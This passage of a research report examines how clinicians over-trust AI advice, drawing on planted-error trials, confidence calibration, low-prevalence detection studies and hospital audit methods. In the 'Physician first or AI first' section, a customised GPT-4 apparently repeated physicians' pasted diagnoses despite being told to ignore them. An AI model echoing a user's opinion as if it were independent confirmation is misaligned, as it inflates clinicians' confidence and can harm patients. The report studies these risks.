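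| None | 40%, 50%, 45% | 45% | Red |
| GPT-5.1 only | 95%, 50%, 45% | 63% | Red |
| GPT-5.1 and one other | 95%, 95%, 50% | 80% | Orange |
| All three, with complete confidence | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The light can still turn red if only one of the three checkers makes the same error, but if all three do, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may be more likely to accept it than if there were no light.

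How often this happens depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each checker misses 10% of errors, all three will miss 1 error in 1,000 if they err independently, but 1 in 10 if they all miss the same errors. Models trained on similar medical texts may well share outdated guidance or overlook the same rare disease, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The planted errors were probably easier for the cue to flag than real errors in a clinic would be. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes that it might not have made itself. When ChatGPT produces a wrong diagnosis on its own, the same model may also rate that diagnosis as correct. A better test would use ChatGPT's real mistakes and report how often the light was red for them.

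A red light on sound advice can also lead a physician to abandon a right answer. The rule makes such false alarms more likely as ChatGPT improves. An average confidence of 90% would produce an orange light with a benchmark of 80% but a red one with a benchmark of 95%, even if the recommendation were equally good.

Neither of the Lahore trials provides evidence on whether physicians' ratings track their ability to catch errors. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) for the first trial and Syfrah for the second list diagnostic scores as outcomes, but no rating of confidence, trust or usefulness. The abstracts don't report any either. The percentage beside the traffic light is the checking models' confidence, not the physician's. The researchers may also have collected ratings, since registrations show only what was planned. The registrations mention overconfidence in technology as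 a possible cause of automation bias, and a trust rating for each recommendation would have helped to test that.

### Medical students with misleading explanations

A trial in China did record confidence. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but hadn't begun their main clinical rotations. All of them answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group got no explanations, one got correct AI explanations, and one got misleading AI explanations. The misleading explanations were plausible and often used true premises to support a false conclusion. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) gives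 the detailed results.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about half a point, but only the misleading ones had a clear effect on accuracy. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence was not useful for spotting mistakes.

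Students may simply feel surer when they agree with the AI, which could explain this result even if misleading explanations didn't damage their ability to judge their own knowledge. With correct explanations, the answers that agree with the AI are right, so confidence appears to track accuracy. With misleading explanations, a student can be right only by disagreeing with the AI, and any doubt this causes could cancel out the confidence that comes from knowing the answer. Under either account, a clinic would face the same practical problem: a doctor's confidence would be least informative when the tool was wrong.

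The students' low scores make the result hard to apply to doctors. If each question had five options, as questions on the real exam commonly do, guessing would get 20% right, almost exactly what the students scored without help. When people are guessing, their confidence can't reflect much knowledge. The group with misleading explanations also gave only about 83 right answers out of 925, a small sample for judging how confident students were when right.

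The lack of benefit from correct explanations is also puzzling. Misleading explanations raised the share of all answers that went to one particular wrong option from about 20% to 64%, while correct explanations raised the share for the right option by only 2 percentage points. Students who followed the misleading explanations so readily should have followed the correct ones too, if both kinds pointed equally clearly to an answer. Perhaps the misleading ones pointed to an answer more clearly. Teng's team concludes that AI misinformation does more harm than correct guidance does good, but that may be true only of these explanations.

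### Physician first or AI first

Forming an opinion before consulting ChatGPT might protect doctors from its mistakes. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order matters with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. A customised GPT-4 gave its own analysis of each vignette and could also compare its diagnoses with the physician's and comment on disagreements. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

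Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI by itself averaged 87%.

Everett's team compares these scores with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. But that figure comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, not from a separate group, so part of their improvement could come from a second look at the case. An earlier trial with the same vignettes found no significant improvement with an uncustomised GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the customised design, but their participants' greater experience with AI may also have contributed. Only 8% had never used generative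 AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The trial included no planted errors, and the AI was usually right, so physicians who deferred to it would mostly have benefited. The results therefore don't conflict with Columbia DBMI's warning, based on the dermatology experiment, that seeing the AI's output first makes clinicians defer to it more. Testing which order helps doctors catch errors would require enough cases in which the AI was wrong.

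Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendations, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterwards in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8% of the total. In a later survey, 96% of the physicians who saw the AI first and 97% of those who saw it second said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses. The survey asked about the tool as a whole and almost everyone gave the same answer, so it can't show whether confidence rose in the 12 cases where the score fell.

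At least one physician caught the AI wrongly stating that a patient had a fever. The vignette gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the physician pointed this out, the AI corrected itself. Such a mistake is easy to check against the case, unlike a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

Letting the physician answer first created another problem, because the physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in 3% when the AI had. The researchers had told the AI to ignore the physician's answers in its own analysis, but they think the answers influenced it anyway. A physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may then become more confident because it repeated her own opinion. She could avoid this by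 writing down her diagnosis and asking the AI for its own before showing it hers.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

Knowing more about AI may not make people better at judging their work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT-4o to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people in earlier research who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a second experiment by the same team, with 452 people.

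Participants with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. A person can know how an LLM generates text and still miss an error in its reasoning.

However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to become more AI-literate, so the result doesn't show that training causes overconfidence. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as being more enthusiastic about it. The participants also weren't doctors working in their own field, who have more knowledge to check an answer against.

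Research on medical students is more hopeful, but much of it relies on self-reports. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with AI under the supervision of senior clinicians later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Ong's team suggests that supervision may explain why these students fared better than Teng's. But the critical thinking scores also came from questionnaires, and a student who rates her own critical thinking highly may still miss an AI's errors.

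Experiments on short lessons outside medicine have produced mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint whose title says that a short AI-literacy intervention "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". A hospital could test its own course by giving doctors a mix of sound recommendations and a few with planted errors, both before and after the course, and counting how many of each they reject.

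## What misplaced trust means for human review in clinics

Hospitals that adopt AI usually make a clinician responsible for checking its output. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, says this changes the clinician's role from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", and calls the clinician the "final filter". It warns that the arrangement relies on people to review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

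More physicians now have this role. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) had 1,692 respondents, and 72% of those who answered the question used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The share using AI to draft replies to patients rose from 9% to 19%, and the share using it to assist with diagnosis from 12% to 17%. More than a quarter of respondents had received no training in AI from any source.

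### Errors that get past the reviewer

The number of AI errors that reach patients depends on how much output the tool produces, how often it is wrong and how often the reviewer misses the mistake:

errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × miss rate

Suppose doctors review 1,000 AI-drafted replies, 7% are unsafe, and the doctors miss 70% of the unsafe ones. Then 49 unsafe replies reach patients (1,000 × 0.07 × 0.70).

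The two rates come from different studies and settings, so 49 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real clinic. Oncologists in Chen's experiment considered roughly 7% of GPT-4's replies to invented cancer patients a risk of severe harm, and primary care doctors in Biro's simulation missed close to 70% of planted errors. The calculation also assumes that doctors start from every draft. If they used only 20%, as in the live pilots, and chose those at random, about 10 unsafe replies would get through.

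The doctors in this example catch 21 of the 70 unsafe drafts, so the tool seems to them to be unsafe about 2% of the time, not 7%. They could sincerely call it trustworthy, and their ratings would not reflect the 49 drafts they missed. If a second tool produced only 30 unsafe drafts per 1,000 and the doctors again caught 21, the two tools would seem about equally safe to them, but 49 unsafe replies would reach patients with the first tool and 9 with the second.

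### Rare errors and better tools

A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but doctors may also become less likely to catch each one. Whether patients are safer depends on which change is larger.

| Unsafe drafts | Share that doctors miss | Unsafe replies sent per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70% | 49 |
| 6% | 90% | 54 |
| 2% | 90% | 18 |

A small improvement in the tool can therefore make matters worse if doctors stop reading carefully, but a large one almost certainly helps. If fewer than 49 in 1,000 drafts were unsafe, fewer unsafe replies would reach patients than in the original example, even if nobody checked the drafts.

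Most of the experiments with planted errors can't show how much worse detection becomes when errors are rare, because they made the AI wrong in a fifth to a half of cases. The best evidence comes from research on cancer screening, where cancers are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

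The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work but only 12% of the same cancers in a later laboratory session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. Both the setting and the frequency of cancer had changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment with a matching result, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

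Older research on vigilance found something similar when people watched for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is a different task, because a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Even with time to look again, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", but their ability to tell whether a target was present didn't reliably change. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when experimenters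 told people after each image whether they had been right. Doctors seldom get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be weaker in clinics than in many laboratories.

A change in criterion alone could matter a good deal for AI review. The radiologists' criterion in Evans's experiment was about 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, by the signal detection formulas used earlier for the vignettes. If the criterion in Choudhury's vignette experiment had risen by the same amount, with no change in sensitivity, participants would have caught about 33% of the wrong advice instead of 50%, and rejected about 8% of the right advice instead of 16.5%. This is only an illustration, since looking for a tumour is different from judging written advice.

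A more direct test used a simulated AI, though the participants weren't clinicians. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people online to look for a letter T among similar shapes. A box marked whatever the AI had identified as a T, and the researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. When the AI was very accurate, people were less likely to notice its mistakes. They also found it much harder to notice a T the AI had missed than a box around the wrong shape, which suggests omissions would remain a problem with better clinical tools.

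### What studies and pilots measure

Researchers seldom measure calibration, which is how well clinicians' trust matches a tool's accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Among these, 41 used self-reports, 17 used observed behaviour such as overriding the AI, and only 6 used a measure of calibration. Some studies used more than one method.

About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result, but that could mean better accuracy, faster work or users accepting the tool. Few studies measured the effects on patients. The review also covers 11 studies of AI for administration and documentation, where a clinician or other staff member checks and signs off the AI's output, much as a doctor does with a drafted reply. Nine of these studies collected users' views through interviews, observation or comments, and only four compared the output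 with a known right answer.

Pilots of AI-drafted replies have a similar gap. They typically record how many drafts clinicians use, how long replies take and how satisfied or burdened clinicians feel. These measures can accurately show that a tool makes doctors less exhausted, and a hospital may well want to buy it for that reason. But the results could be the same whether the doctors caught most of the unsafe drafts or almost none.

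### Whether awareness of the risk protects

Clinicians generally know that people can rely on AI too much. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians in intensive care, emergency medicine and other hospital settings at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. They found that 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks to patients, and only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Three-quarters would trust an AI's recommendation for a stable patient, but only 44% would trust one for a critically ill patient.

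These are sensible attitudes, but the survey measured opinions rather than behaviour, and only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. One nurse reported trusting AI only 50% and still going through the reasoning independently. That may be true, but doctors in several experiments followed wrong advice even though they rated it lower than correct advice.

Clinicians who agree that over-reliance is dangerous may also be thinking of other people. When the American Medical Association asked physicians about a related risk, that AI will erode doctors' skills, 70% of respondents were concerned about students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Early-career doctors may be at greater risk, but a doctor who thinks the risk is mainly to others has less reason to check her own decisions.

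Warnings about AI errors sometimes change behaviour. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task, though the participants weren't medical experts. But in Kıyak's trial with medical students, a general warning about ChatGPT's mistakes failed. Showing people the mistakes may work better than telling them about them. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a paper on selecting job applicants, cites earlier research in which people who had met a system's errors during training checked its output more afterwards. However, people who check more don't necessarily catch more errors, and in Qazi's first trial even doctors with 20 hours of AI training scored much lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

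### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on the system's output), and disregard or override that output. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

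In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that the FDA has also published transparency principles for AI that counts as a medical device, one of which concerns how well the human and the AI perform together.

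Article 14 and the American exemption both cover what reviewers are able to do, and neither sets a share of errors they must catch. A tool could show its reasons clearly without improving decisions, as in the intensive-care experiment where explanations had almost no effect on the doses doctors chose. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* warns that human oversight can create a false sense of security if the people responsible for it fail systematically. To know whether its reviewers are failing, a hospital has to measure how many errors they catch.

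### Audits with planted errors

The most direct method is to put known errors into the normal flow of AI output and count how many the reviewers catch. The mammography experiment shows that researchers can do this in a working hospital. Evans and colleagues gave each added case a fictitious name and a matching record, and blocked it from producing an official report. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks, but they found it hard to set up.

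An audit of drafted replies would need similar precautions. The hospital could attach each flawed draft to a message from an invented patient, or intercept the reply before it reached a real patient. Either would take some of the doctors' time, and they might resent a test they hadn't agreed to. The audit should also include drafts that experts have confirmed are sound, so that the hospital can measure how often doctors wrongly reject them.

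Keeping planted errors rare makes the test realistic but slow. If the true miss rate is 70%, a hospital needs about 81 planted errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. At one planted error per 100 drafts, that takes about 8,100 drafts. Twenty doctors who each review 50 drafts a day would finish in about eight working days, but estimating each doctor's miss rate separately would take about 160 days. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of error the hospital had planted, since doctors who catch misspelt drug names might still miss an omitted warning.

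An audit may not improve detection, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to help people find rare targets. Of the several remedies researchers tried, only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. A hospital could give reviewers a short practice session with many flawed drafts before they start work, but it should check whether they then reject more good drafts.

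### Reviews of overrides and accepted output

A cheaper method is to review the cases in which clinicians overrode the AI. Software can often log these, and a second clinician can judge whether the first was right to reject the output. The review shows a hospital examples of the tool's mistakes and of good advice that clinicians rejected. It can't measure the miss rate, because missed errors are in outputs that clinicians accepted. The two invented tools above would each produce 21 justified overrides per 1,000 drafts, although more than five times as many unsafe replies are sent with one as with the other.

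To find the missed errors, the hospital also has to review a sample of accepted drafts. In the original example, about 5% of the accepted drafts are unsafe, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 10 unsafe drafts. If the second reviewer also missed 70% of errors, she would find only about 3, and the hospital would underestimate the problem. She therefore needs more time than the first reviewer had, and preferably a checklist or the patient's later history.

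Errors of omission are especially easy to miss in these records. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. If a doctor then misses a diagnosis, the incident report may record only her mistake, because the AI made no recommendation for her to override. The paper offers no data on how often this happens, but its reasoning suggests that hospitals should also review a sample of cases in which the AI flagged nothing.

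### An independent answer before the AI's

A hospital can also ask clinicians to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This shows whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one, which neither of the other methods does. Many researchers also hope answering first will make clinicians harder to mislead, but the evidence is mixed.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea with an AI that gradually failed. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing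 the AI's answer, and the other half saw the AI's answer first.

The AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, so the participants' accuracy on these is also their error detection rate. It was 52% for those who answered before seeing the AI's advice and 65% for those who saw its advice first, so answering first didn't help. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture in these recordings, which could have affected the two groups differently. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that an independent answer is enough to protect against bad advice.

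Participants' average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 as the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly. Participants who first answered without the AI also became less confident in those answers, although the answers' accuracy hadn't changed significantly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted their own judgement when they should have doubted the AI. The researchers also argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to notice such failures, because they can monitor a tool's output across many patients.

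An independent answer takes time. This is a particular problem for drafted replies, because a doctor who has already written her own reply gains little from a draft. Hospitals could limit the extra work by asking for a first answer in a small random sample of cases. That would be enough to estimate how often the tool misleads its users, but it would not protect patients in the other cases.

### The case for keeping ratings

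Ratings are still a good way to find out whether a tool fits into clinicians' work. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 91% of respondents said it was important that a tool not disrupt their workflow, and one nurse said people would avoid a tool that required more clicks. A short questionnaire would probably reveal a badly placed button, which a planted-error audit wouldn't. Ratings can also identify features that don't help, such as the explanations in Nagendran's first experiment.

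Ratings may also help predict whether clinicians will adopt a tool. In the technology acceptance model, one of the frameworks behind the Emory survey, perceived usefulness and ease of use are the main reasons people adopt new software. This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it, because it recorded reactions to mock alerts and hypothetical patients, not use of a real tool. Adoption also matters for safety, because a tool can't catch a doctor's mistakes if she doesn't use it.

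Hospitals that run audits could also, with little extra work, ask doctors to rate their trust in each audited draft. These ratings would show whether doctors have doubts about the errors they accept, which the published results of Choudhury's experiment do not settle.
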